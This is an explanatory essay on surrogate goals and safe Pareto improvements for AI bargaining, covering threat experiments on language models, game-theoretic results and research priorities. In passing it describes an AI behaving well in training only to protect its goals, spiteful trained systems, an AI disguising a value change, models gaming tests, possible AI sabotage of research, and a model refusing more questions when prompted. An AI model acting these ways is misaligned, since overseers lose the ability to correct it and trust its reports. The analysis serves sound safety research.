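They also wrote 1,216 further scenarios to test whether models would start protecting money when nobody was making a threat. Some were deliberately confusing, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house full of cash.

| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when there was no threat |
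|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Much worse than the others | A bit over 5%, or over 10% without written reasoning |
| Three-step scaffolding | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |

Fine-tuning and scaffolding also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while prompting altered them. Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Prompting greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because it refused more questions, but did not lower GPT-4's. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step scaffolding method overall, since a model that detects no surrogate threat answers the original question.

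The ranking of the top two methods is less certain than their advantage over prompting. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-step results cover just 55 of the 101 scenarios. The comparison is therefore largely between a weaker model with fine-tuning and stronger models with scaffolding.

In preliminary tests, some models seemed never to give in to threats, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. The researchers had to add instructions with examples to make the models distinguish the two kinds of threat. They suspect that people in the models' training text seldom make pointless threats. If someone demands $100 and threatens to bake nine very salty loaves, a reader may reasonably assume that the person threatened has some reason to want to prevent this.

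A model that gives in to anything phrased as a threat would be easy to exploit. In the threat model, a threatener would gain 6 per threat instead of 4 if it could get the same 60 percent of targets to yield by threatening something it could do at no loss to itself. It would not need to cause harm, but it would have more reason to make demands. A surrogate goal is useful only if the agent responds to threats against the chosen surrogate and not to other odd threats.

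The models were fine-tuned in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared, and nobody seems to have published a repeat on newer models. The tests DiGiovanni describes concern whether models reject or foreclose such remedies, not whether they can implement a surrogate goal. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in detecting and rewriting threats. They might also be better at noticing that a surrogate threat is harmless, which could make it harder to get them to respond as if it were harmful.

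*Research priorities for preventing threats* asked whether contemporary AI methods could learn to use surrogate goals. The experiments show that language models can imitate having one in simple cases, where the only choice is whether to give in. A target with more options might respond to a negative advertising campaign by running positive advertisements, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiments also tested only the target, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe the target had the surrogate goal or which threat to make.

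### Threateners who ignore the surrogate

A threatener may know something about its own costs that makes the harmful threat more attractive. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem. Suppose the target believes that carrying out the harmful threat would cost the threatener 5, but the threatener already has the equipment and would lose only 2. The threatener expects 5.2 from the harmful threat and 4 from the surrogate threat to burn 5, so it ignores the surrogate.

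The target could win this threatener over by giving in to surrogate threats 68 percent of the time instead of 60, which would also be worth 5.2 to the threatener. The target would then lose an average of 6.8 per threat, compared with 46 without a surrogate. The higher rate would benefit other threateners too, so more of them might make threats, but the target would still lose less overall unless the number of threats rose almost sevenfold.

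Spite causes a similar problem, because it makes a threatener less reluctant to carry out the harmful threat but no less reluctant to burn money. A slightly spiteful threatener might accept a surrogate that is easy enough to carry out, but a threatener that gains from the harm itself has no reason to accept any surrogate.

Threats that affect several agents are also hard to redirect. Baumann imagines that Alice's relatives want her to live and that each adopts a different surrogate goal. A threat to kill her pressures the whole family, while a threat to make her sphere pressures only her. Several AIs might also want to protect the same city. They could choose a common surrogate, but each might prefer an unusual one of its own so that fewer threats would affect it. Baumann thinks the surrogates would need to overlap in the same way as the original goals, which would take much coordination.

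Partial success would still be valuable. If nine in ten threateners switched and nothing else changed, the expected harm would fall from 40 to 4 per threat. A threatener that ignored the surrogate would leave the target no worse off, as long as the target still responded to harmful threats in the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that a target could respond less readily to harmful threats to push threateners towards the surrogate, but that would increase the danger from any threatener too incompetent to notice.

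### Extortion would still pay

A surrogate goal doesn't stop the threatener from collecting 10 whenever the target gives in. The threatener may use the money to become more powerful, and perhaps to harm people in ways unrelated to threats. Baumann accepts this limitation and argues that preventing the worst outcomes would already achieve a lot. That seems right if the main concern is suffering on a vast scale, because a transfer of money is a small loss by comparison. The argument is less convincing if the threatener demands weapons or control over other people.

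Owners can combine surrogate goals with measures that make extortion less profitable, such as laws against it or a policy of refusing more often. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate first, so that a threatener that wants to punish the agent for resisting will aim the punishment at the surrogate too.

### When protected owners take more risks

People with insurance sometimes take less care, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. The owner of an agent with a surrogate goal has a similar temptation. If the agent refuses to give in to a threat to burn money, the owner loses nothing, so the owner would like the agent to refuse every time.

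Suppose the owner secretly lowers the rate at which the agent gives in to surrogate threats from 60 to 20 percent. A threatener that knows this expects to lose 2 by threatening to burn money and to gain 4 by threatening real harm, so it goes back to the harmful threat. If the owner lowers both rates to 20 percent, a well-informed threatener will make neither threat. But one that has already bound itself, expecting 60 percent of its targets to yield, will carry out the harmful threat 80 percent of the time instead of 40, which doubles the expected harm from such threateners to 80. If the number of threats stays the same, the surrogate still reduces the total harm as long as fewer than half of the threateners ignore it.

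A company could cause this without meaning to. It might try several bargaining agents and keep whichever earned the most. With surrogate goals in place, agents that refused demands more often would cost their owners less, so the company would gradually select for refusal. A company that avoided selecting this way could lose business to competitors that didn't.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that others will accept such an arrangement only if it doesn't encourage more aggressive bargaining. One test it is considering is whether an agent bargains as it would if it knew in advance that the other side would ignore the surrogate. The owner who cut the rate to 20 percent would fail this test. An agent that truly cared about its surrogate goal would pass more easily, because it would see burning 5 as a loss of 100 and have no reason to become reckless. But its owner would also have to leave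 the bargaining to the agent and count each burned 5 as a loss of 100 when deciding which agents to keep.

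## Can rivals limit the damage of conflict without agreeing on a fair split?

A surrogate goal makes threats against one agent less harmful. Two rivals could also agree in advance that, if their talks fail, they will do something less destructive than they otherwise would. Like a surrogate goal, such an agreement can be a *safe Pareto improvement*, or SPI, a change that leaves every party at least as well off as they would have been without it, no matter how they would have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea for people who leave a negotiation to representatives, such as AI systems. The paper examined whether people could change their representatives' instructions so that everyone was certain to do at least as well, without having to estimate how the representatives would play.

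That certainty matters because ordinary compromises depend on such estimates. Suppose two AI systems play Chicken. A player who dares while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets 1. A coin toss to decide who swerves is worth 3 to each. If each system expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects 5 and turns down the coin toss, although they can't both be right. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe two further obstacles. Everyone may be unsure how the game would go, and a player may pretend to expect its favourite outcome to get a better deal.

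An SPI avoids these problems because it is an improvement whichever side is right. It also doesn't require the two sides to agree on what is fair. If one side thinks it deserves 60 percent and the other thinks they should split equally, each can keep its view and its demand.

### Keeping the demands and dropping the doomsday device

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two agents negotiate over the values of a powerful successor. Agent A will demand a 50 percent share whatever happens. Agent B will demand 80 percent and set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 percent, so the talks fail and B sets off the device.

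In a *renegotiation*, each agent keeps its original plan and adds a clause to it. If the talks fail and the other agent has a matching clause, both will try to take over by force, but without a doomsday device. If the other agent has no such clause, the original plan applies. When both agents have the clause, A still demands 50 percent and B still demands 80 percent, so the talks fail. But both are better off, because they prefer an ordinary struggle to the device.

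The agents don't have to know each other's plans to see that the clause is safe. If A had been planning to accept 20 percent, B would get its 80 percent and the clause would never apply. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) mentions a version that avoids fighting, in which the parties replace a war over territory with a lottery that has the same odds as the war.

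### The same incentives with less damage

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's main example adds an option to Chicken. The second player can *concede*, which gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing. Each cell below lists the first player's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second dares | Second swerves | Second concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **First swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

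The second player always does better by swerving than by conceding, so it would never concede in the ordinary game. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, 8, which the players can share if they can commit to payments.

They do this through a *token game*. Each player secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The words have no effect by themselves, but the players have committed in advance to act on them as follows:

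- If only the first player wrote "dare", the second concedes and the first pays it 3. They end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1.
- If only the second player wrote "dare", the second concedes and the first pays it 5. They get 3 and 5 instead of 1 and 5.
- If both wrote "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays it 4, so each gets 4 instead of 3.
- If both wrote "dare", a random device makes them both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise. Each gets −2 on average instead of −9.

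Every payoff *v* from the original game has become 0.5*v* + 2.5, so the best payoff is still 5 and all the others are higher. Halving every payoff and adding a constant doesn't change which risks are worth taking. In both games, a player should dare only if it thinks the chance of the other daring is less than one in six.

Game theorists call two games with this relationship *isomorphic*. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players would play isomorphic games in the same way and would never choose an option that is always worse than another. Players who would have crashed in the original game therefore both write "dare", and each loses 2 instead of 9. The first assumption is reasonable for agents that maximise their average payoff. It might fail for a language model that had picked up a human dread of disasters, because it might dare more readily when the worst result was only −2.

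Token games also make the commitments easier to check. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method gives the representatives new goals, and others must verify that they act on them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) instead uses promises that observers can check afterwards by watching what the players do. Courts could enforce such promises, or players might keep them to protect their reputations. This approach would suit two companies better than two AIs fighting for control of the world, because by the time anyone detected a broken promise, there might be no court able to punish it.

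An outsider could use the same reasoning. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers a friend who can choose which game two players play. The friend can sometimes work out that one game is better for both players without predicting how either game would turn out. Designers of a marketplace for AI agents could compare rules this way.

### No worse than giving in

An SPI is better for everyone if everyone uses it, but each agent must also want to use it. DiGiovanni and colleagues study whether agents would want to when they act through computer programs and can read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants must agree on a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both sides get nothing.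 This can happen if each assistant insists on its own favourite because it expects the other to back down.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, neither side has to accept less than 1, its payoff from giving in completely. Their general result guarantees each player at least its lowest payoff among all *efficient* outcomes, those in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.

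In the threat model used earlier, the efficient outcomes range from the target paying 10 to the threatener dropping its demand. The guarantee is therefore 0 for the threatener and −10 for the target. Without renegotiation, a refused threat leaves the threatener with −5 and the target with −100. With renegotiation, they might agree that the target will destroy 10 units of its own resources and the threatener won't carry out the threat. The threatener then gains nothing, and the target loses as much as if it had paid.

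To reach such an outcome, each program announces a set of fallback outcomes it would accept, and the set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule chosen beforehand picks an outcome from the overlap, so the players don't have to propose the same fallback. A player can safely offer any fallback that is no better for its opponent than giving in, because the opponent then gains nothing by holding out for it.

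The proof depends on three main assumptions. The players commit simultaneously, so neither can influence the other by going first. They can read each other's programs precisely, including how a program would have responded to a different opponent. They are also certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate or for offering these fallbacks. Even then, the proof shows only that a player does at least as well by making the offer. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an indifferent player will make it.

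The argument for the third assumption is that punishment would be self-defeating. If A offers a fallback only to opponents that don't bargain harder against agents willing to renegotiate, B would lose the fallback by bargaining harder. But the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that B might not look at A's offer in such detail, and might bargain harder against any agent that uses SPIs. It also notes that the published procedure makes its offer unconditionally, which invites exploitation. A conditional offer appears to solve this, but the Center has yet to confirm it formally. Unpublished work that the Center is still checking suggests that the players may not have to commit simultaneously.

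The guarantee may also be worth little. If a threatener demands control over a population it intends to abuse, giving in could be almost as bad as having the threat carried out. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players can improve their position in every round of renegotiation and still finish barely above the guaranteed minimum. This can happen if each player expects the other to offer nearly everything in the last round, and so offers very little.

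### How often is an improvement available?

To find out how often SPIs exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, or 350,000 in all, with random payoffs between 0 and 1. They removed the options that no sensible player would choose and then searched for the best SPI of each kind. The gains below are the two players' combined gains and assume that all the remaining outcomes of the original game are equally likely.

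| What the players can commit to | Games with an SPI | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|
| A single outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| New goals for their representatives | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| A token game | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| A token game, with the option to destroy their own resources | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| A token game with payments between them | 46.3% | 0.151 |

Payments make by far the largest difference. However, 71 percent of the games in the last row have only SPIs that help one player and leave the other as well off as before. Both players can gain in about 13 percent of all the games. A player that gains nothing has no reason to object, but also little reason to set up the agreement.

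Random games are a poor guide to how often AIs in a real conflict could find an SPI. In ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, no token game with payments is an SPI, even though a crash gives each player −9. The other three outcomes all have the highest possible total payoff, 6, so raising one player's payoff in any of them would lower the other's. The payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 must therefore stay the same, and the only rescaling that leaves all three unchanged also leaves −9 unchanged.

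An outsider can solve this problem by betting on the result. The players sell a contract that pays its holder 24 if both write "dare". If both do, they choose an outcome with a total of 6 instead of crashing, pay the 24, and split the loss of 18 so that each ends up with −9, as in a crash. Their incentives are the same as before, and they keep the price of the contract whatever happens. If the buyer thinks each player will dare one time in six, the contract is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that an SPI of this kind exists in almost every game where the players are not just dividing a fixed total, provided the buyer thinks every plausible outcome is possible and will pay something for any contract with a positive expected value.

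The buyer must have no influence over the game, and the players must not make other commitments before the sale, since such commitments could raise the price by making a crash more likely. The players also must not learn the price until they have played, because knowing it could change what they expect of each other. Rivals too powerful for any court to control might have trouble finding a buyer who trusted them to pay.

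### Which improvement?

Rivals may agree that they need an SPI and still disagree about which one. In the doomsday example, A might propose replacing the device with a lottery at even odds, while B proposes one that B would win 70 percent of the time. Both might prefer either lottery to the device, but if neither gives way, B sets off the device. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*.

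Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how much the players disagreed in the random games where both could gain but preferred different SPIs. With token games and payments, the SPI one player liked best gave the other, on average, only 9 percent of its largest possible gain. The Nash bargaining solution gave each player about 62 percent. When the players could only change their representatives' goals, the figures were 46 and 82 percent. Payments create many more SPIs, but they also leave the players further apart on which one to choose.

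DiGiovanni and colleagues' procedure solves part of this problem because its overlapping sets of fallbacks secure the guaranteed minimum even if the players name different SPIs. The players can still disagree about anything above that minimum, but each has a strong reason to compromise when the alternative is a catastrophe. Even under B's favourite lottery, A avoids the doomsday device, so A loses much more by insisting on its own proposal than by accepting B's.

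### Higher demands when conflict costs less

Other SPIs share the moral hazard of surrogate goals. In the threat model, a binding threat is not worth making if only 20 percent of targets give in, because the threatener would lose 2 on average. Suppose every refusal instead leads to the fallback in which the target destroys 10 units and the threatener does nothing. The threatener no longer loses 5 when a target refuses, so it expects to gain 2 and starts making threats. The target then loses 10 whether it pays or refuses, whereas without the fallback nobody would have threatened it.

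The same thing can happen in a commitment race. In the earlier model, if an SPI reduced each system's loss in a fight from 100 to zero and the systems adjusted to this, both would commit in 4 percent of encounters instead of 0.44 percent, or nine times as often.

The fallback is still an improvement on any given conflict, but it may lead to conflicts that would not otherwise have happened. The Center on Long-Term Risk has two possible tests for whether an agent avoids raising its demands in this way:

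- Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side had not joined the SPI.
- Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join.

An agent can pass the first test but fail the second. Suppose it demands 60 percent from everyone because it expects others to join, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known they would stay out. Its demand doesn't depend on whether a particular rival joins, so that rival loses nothing by joining. But a rival that stays out faces a demand for 60 percent instead of 50, and if the rival refuses, no SPI limits the damage.

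Foreknowledge independence prevents this and so protects rivals that never use SPIs. The Center is less sure exactly why to require it, though some researchers consider it important. It would also be harder to achieve. Oesterheld points out that someone who planned to give an AI a surrogate goal in 20 years might make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train the AI.

Token games avoid part of this problem because they preserve the incentives within the game. A player that would have swerved out of fear of a crash has just as much reason to write "swerve". But they don't control what the players do beforehand. A government that expected any war to end in a token game might build more weapons to improve its position, then have to fight a real war against a rival that refused to play. Renegotiation is more flexible than a token game because it can replace a disaster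 without rescaling every other outcome, but it relies more on the parties not raising their demands.

### An improvement on what?

Oesterheld has identified another gap in the case for SPIs, including surrogate goals. Suppose A's original plan is worth 10 to it on average, and an SPI would raise this to 12. A could also choose a more aggressive plan worth 15. The SPI is better than the original plan, but that gives A no reason to choose it over the aggressive one.

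The gap affects Oesterheld and Conitzer's original results because those results compare an SPI with only one default, in which the representatives play the real game with their principals' real goals. Everyone does at least as well under the SPI as under that default, no matter how the representatives play the game. But an agent that can make other commitments has options besides the default and the SPI.

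One solution is to find an SPI that improves on any plan. If adding a renegotiation clause would raise the value of the aggressive plan from 15 to 16, A should add the clause whichever plan it prefers. DiGiovanni and colleagues aim for this kind of SPI. It closes the gap only if adding the clause doesn't lead the other side to bargain harder, so their assumption about punishment is very important. Another solution, as with surrogate goals, is for agents to adopt the SPI before considering any other commitments. That helps if they can be made to follow this order, but an agent that sees a profitable commitment may not want to wait.

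### Does less damage to the rivals mean less suffering for others?

An SPI guarantees nothing to anyone outside the agreement. When both players write "dare" in Chicken with Concede, their own average loss falls by 78 percent, from 9 to 2, but they still crash five times in twelve. If a crash also causes 10,000 units of suffering among outsiders, the expected suffering falls by only 58 percent, from 10,000 to about 4,200.

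The players could reach the same payoffs without crashing. The second player could concede, the first could pay it 4, and each could then destroy 6 units of its own resources, leaving both with −2. The players have no reason to prefer this method, but it would spare the outsiders completely. The contract with an outside buyer also avoids a real crash, though the players still lose 9 each. Developers who care about third parties should therefore consider how agents carry out an SPI as well as what the agents gain from it.

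Some SPIs could make things worse for outsiders. For example, an SPI could replace a doomsday device, which might kill everyone quickly, with a struggle that could last for years and involve deliberate cruelty. Both rivals might prefer the struggle because each has some chance of winning it. Replacing a real war with a simulated one would prevent most of the harm, unless the simulation was detailed enough to contain minds that could suffer.

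Outsiders also lose if conflicts become more common. In the commitment race above, where fights became nine times as frequent, an SPI would have to cut the suffering from each fight by more than 89 percent to reduce total suffering. If the agents made the same demands as before, any reduction in suffering per fight would reduce the total by the same proportion.

Unlike a spiteful agent, an indifferent one would not want compensation for the harm a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) prevented. A rival that cares about outsiders can insist on a method that spares them, and the indifferent agent loses nothing by agreeing as long as its own payoff stays the same.

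## Is there reason to act before AI systems can bind themselves?

Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) can help only agents that are still free to adopt them. In his 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni agrees that capable AIs will probably use SPIs on their own. The case for acting now is that an early AI, or the company that owns it, might first do something that wiser successors cannot undo.

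As a made-up example, suppose AIs would use such remedies in 90 percent of cases anyway, and work done now would lead them to do so in a quarter of the other 10 percent. That would raise the success rate to 92.5 percent, which matters a lot if the conflicts could cause suffering on a vast scale. But if the same work caused failure in more than about 3 percent of the cases that would have gone well, it would do more harm than good. The more people trust future AI to handle the problem, the more reason they have to worry that work done now will interfere.

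### Mistakes that successors would inherit

An early AI could bind its successor to a demand that rules out a later agreement. People could make similar mistakes on an AI's behalf. In an earlier online exchange about what to leave to future AI, DiGiovanni gave the example of developers who take no precautions other than training an AI to insist on fair splits. Two AIs trained this way but with different ideas of fairness could end up fighting, as in the supercomputer dispute. Advice against this training is useful only if the developers get it in time.

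He also argued that early AIs may understand commitment races less well than the few people who specialise in them, because skill at other problems does not guarantee skill at these. Some preparation also takes time. If rivals will trust an AI's promises only after inspecting it, somebody has to develop a way to inspect it before it needs to make a promise.

Even if nobody rules out a remedy, AIs might adopt it only after the first serious conflict has begun. The Center on Long-Term Risk puts less emphasis on this danger because asking companies to keep a remedy available is less controversial than asking them to use it.

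### Why the order could matter

Surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other commitments about bargaining. Suppose, for example, that an AI will negotiate next year with a rival that can threaten mass suffering, and must decide this year how much to demand. A modest demand would certainly get it 45. A demand for 60 would succeed 80 percent of the time, but otherwise the rival would carry out its threat, which the AI counts as a loss of 100. The higher demand has an expected value of 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = 28, so the AI chooses the modest one.

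Now suppose the AI knows that its owner will give it a surrogate goal before the talks, so that the rival will threaten to burn money instead. The AI doesn't yet mind money being burned, so it values the higher demand at 0.8 × 60 = 48 and commits to demanding 60. If it had received the surrogate goal before committing, it would have counted the burning as a loss of 100 and chosen 45 again.

The rival does worse against the higher demand, so if it foresees what the AI will do, it has a reason to ignore the surrogate and keep threatening real suffering. The AI then has an aggressive demand without the protection that made it attractive. If the rival still gives way 80 percent of the time, one negotiation in five ends in suffering that the modest demand would have avoided. A developer could cause the same problem by training an AI to bargain hard now in anticipation of adding a surrogate goal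 later.

The argument is strongest if rivals insist on foreknowledge independence, meaning that an agent makes the demands it would have made if it had known the other side would not take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk has not settled whether rivals need to insist on this. In principle, an AI could satisfy the condition in either order by choosing its demand as though no surrogate goal were coming. But a rival would have to verify what the AI would have done in a situation that never arose. It may be easier to check that the AI has a certain goal and that its owner has left all the bargaining to it. The Center plans to study whether this check could replace the harder one.

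### The case for waiting

One reader of the 2026 agenda asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work all this out for themselves, and how we could learn anything about such AIs from testing current models. He also thought too few people work on conceptual alignment for any of them to spend time on something so specialised.

There is a good case for his view. To convince an equally capable rival that it has bound itself, an AI may have to understand its own design well enough to prove what it will do. An AI that can do this can presumably also understand the published work on surrogate goals, which its developers may well have included in its training data. AI assistants could also speed up the research so much that work done now would matter only if people needed the answers before those assistants arrived. Clifton and colleagues accepted much of this in 2022. They recommended working out how to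 use such assistants to prevent conflict and giving less priority to questions that can wait.

DiGiovanni replied that he didn't expect the agenda's short argument to be very compelling by itself, because he wrote it for readers who already share the Center's priorities. As for the tests, he pointed out that AI safety researchers often study current systems to prepare for dangerous ones, and asked why that should work less well here.

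One possible answer is that a more capable model may learn about SPIs on its own, so a current model's ignorance of them is weak evidence about its successors. Habits are stronger evidence. If a model helps users make irreversible threats whenever they ask, for example, greater capability might only make that help more effective.

### Can AI already do the research?

The Center on Long-Term Risk remarked informally in April 2026 that models reason poorly about SPIs, and models have improved since. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers also changed which tasks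 they delegated, so better models may not account for the whole increase.

This is a good reason not to treat the April remark as a description of models at the end of 2026. But it doesn't show that those models reason well about bargaining, because their abilities are very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

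Checking the work may be harder than producing it. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three AI-generated mathematics manuscripts the day after releasing them, because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Computers can check a formal proof, but there is no similar way to check an argument about whether a rival would punish an AI for using an SPI.

The Center is therefore building a benchmark to learn which parts of its research it can trust AIs to do. The tasks include reproducing unpublished results and spotting where a document confuses different meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs". The Center plans to keep the benchmark private for now, because companies could use it to train models that are better at conceptual reasoning in general. It is less worried about sabotage by the AIs, since SPIs are meant to benefit every party. Even a misaligned AI has no clear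 reason to spoil the research, though a spiteful one might.

Faster AI progress also leaves less time to act. The independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. If AI speeds up its own development, good research assistants may arrive sooner, but so may systems that can bind themselves. Waiting is safe only if the assistants arrive first and people have enough time to act on the assistants' findings.

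### Would aligned AI be enough?

An AI is *intent-aligned* if it tries to do what the people it works for want. If intent alignment were enough to prevent unwanted conflict, researchers might do better to work on alignment alone. In 2022, Clifton and colleagues examined whether it is enough. They called a conflict *unendorsed* if the AI's overseer, reflecting at the time of deployment, would not have approved of it. This includes conflicts the overseer approves only later, perhaps after the AI's advice has distorted their judgment.

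Two things must go wrong for two intent-aligned AIs to get into such a conflict. At least one AI must lack a skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what its overseer wants, and consulting the overseer must fail to prevent the conflict. If an AI misjudged one serious negotiation in ten, and consultation missed one in ten of those mistakes, only one negotiation in a hundred would go wrong. But the two failures could have the same cause, such as a crisis that moves too fast for the AI or its overseer to think properly. Consultation would then miss more of the mistakes, and if it missed half, five negotiations in a hundred would go wrong.

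Intent alignment could greatly reduce the danger, but it is not enough to remove it. An AI system cannot consult its overseers if a catastrophe has already killed them or cut them off. Consultation may also come too late if developers have settled on a design that cannot make credible promises or safely share private information. And intent alignment does not prevent a conflict that the overseers really want.

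Intent alignment may not be necessary either. Suppose developers train two security systems together and keep whichever one earns more approval from its human supervisors. Each system gains by making the other look bad, so training may give both the goal of harming a rival. Clifton and colleagues point out that the developers can see this danger without knowing exactly what goals the systems will acquire. The developers can remove one source of spite by no longer rewarding the systems for outdoing each other, even if the systems turn out to be misaligned in other ways.

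Developers have to shape an AI's goals early in training, because once it understands the training process, it may behave well only to protect the goals it already has, and later rewards may not change them. A system that learns to harm one particular rival might not be spiteful towards others, although training in several competitive environments makes wider spite more likely. In its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk described unpublished research on whether training in games where one player's gain is the other's loss makes models spiteful.

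### What developers could do now

Some precautions require very little confidence in the theory. DiGiovanni proposes, at a minimum, instructing intent-aligned AIs to be careful with difficult questions of decision theory, especially when they think they must act without consulting anyone. The people they consult would also need to know enough to give a good answer.

The table compares this with four other steps.

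| Step | Cost | Can developers reverse it? | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for unwise commitments | Staff time | Yes | Models learn to pass the tests without reasoning any better |
| Telling AIs to consult people before committing | Slower decisions | Yes | A faster rival commits first |
| Adding material on bargaining to training data | Small | Mostly by retraining | AIs that expect milder conflicts make higher demands |
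| Allowing surrogate goals in rules against value changes | A short clause | Only while people can still edit the rule | An AI disguises another change as a surrogate goal |
| Delaying the date when commitments become binding | Some lost deals | Yes, while people control the AI | Protective commitments come too late |

Testing looks safest, because a bad test changes nothing until a developer acts on the result. The exception to rules against value changes is short but riskier, because it would take effect only when no human was available to correct a mistake.

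The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions adding good resources on SPIs to training material as one simple option for companies. But if the ordering argument is right, an AI that learns about SPIs before it sets its demands may expect conflict to do less damage and so demand more. The material would need to explain this problem as well as the remedy. The Center is also considering a checklist of decisions that could rule out SPIs. It may drop the idea if the danger comes mainly from commitment races, which a checklist would do little to stop, or if knowing about SPIs would be enough to prevent most mistakes.

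The Center's main worry about its tests is that they might lead developers to delay commitments that would have supported an SPI. Suppose a company makes every commitment provisional for 30 days, and a rival decides on day 10 what to threaten. A surrogate goal that becomes binding on day 30 would come too late to influence that choice.

The company could instead delay demands and let safeguards take effect immediately, in line with the argument about surrogate goals. Someone would then have to decide which commitments are safeguards. An agent that promises never to give in to extortion sees the promise as protection, but if the two sides disagree about what is fair, the other side may see it as a demand.

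### Is an early safeguard a move in the race?

The first agent to adopt a safeguard can gain an unfair advantage. In the doomsday example, both sides preferred a lottery to the device, but A wanted even odds and B wanted a 70 percent chance of winning. If B binds itself to accept only its preferred lottery, and A learns of this while still free to choose, A does best to accept. This makes the outcome less destructive, but B gets its preferred odds by winning a commitment race.

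A threatener loses nothing when its target first adopts a surrogate goal that leaves the threatener's incentives unchanged. In the threat model, the threatener expects to gain 4 whether it threatens suffering or the surrogate. The target only has to adopt the goal before it makes other commitments and before threateners decide what to threaten, and doesn't need to do so before other agents adopt surrogate goals of their own.

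Adopting a safeguard early still means choosing it with little knowledge. An AI might pick a surrogate that its eventual rivals cannot verify, or that new technology makes too easy to threaten. It would be safer to commit to the conditions a surrogate must meet and choose the details later, if rivals would believe such an open-ended promise.

It is also unclear how the order of commitments affects SPIs in general. The main proof that agents would want to use them assumes that everyone commits at once. DiGiovanni wants to study what happens when an agent announces its commitment first to influence the others. If agreeing on an SPI is harder when another agent has already committed, waiting too long could rule one out. Companies would then have a reason to hurry, and would again face pressure, though milder, to commit before learning enough.

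### How few people work on this

The Center on Long-Term Risk has the most visible programme on preventing AIs from losing access to SPIs, and the programme is very small. In its review of 2025, the Center reported that its executive director stepped down in January and its research director left in August. It sought $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget, which also covers other work. The Rundown AI puts the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI agents at $2,400 a day, so $400,000 would pay for one such researcher's use for about 167 days.

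The Center had begun drafting policies to propose to AI companies and planned to turn them into concrete requests in 2026. At a workshop in February, outside participants stressed the need to clarify the concepts and test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. The agenda that followed in April still includes a pitch to technical staff at AI companies, but for now the pitch is limited to ways of keeping SPIs possible that take little effort.

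By the summer, the Center on Long-Term Risk said that "very limited capacity" was holding back the work. One of its eight summer fellows was studying SPIs, while six worked on the personalities of language models. The center scheduled a four-week online course for August, requiring five to seven hours a week and no expertise, partly to find people to hire.

So few researchers work on this problem that moving all of them to alignment would add very little to that much larger field. This weakens the objection that the work takes scarce researchers away from alignment. Having so few researchers also means there are few people to notice if a proposed safeguard would make things worse.
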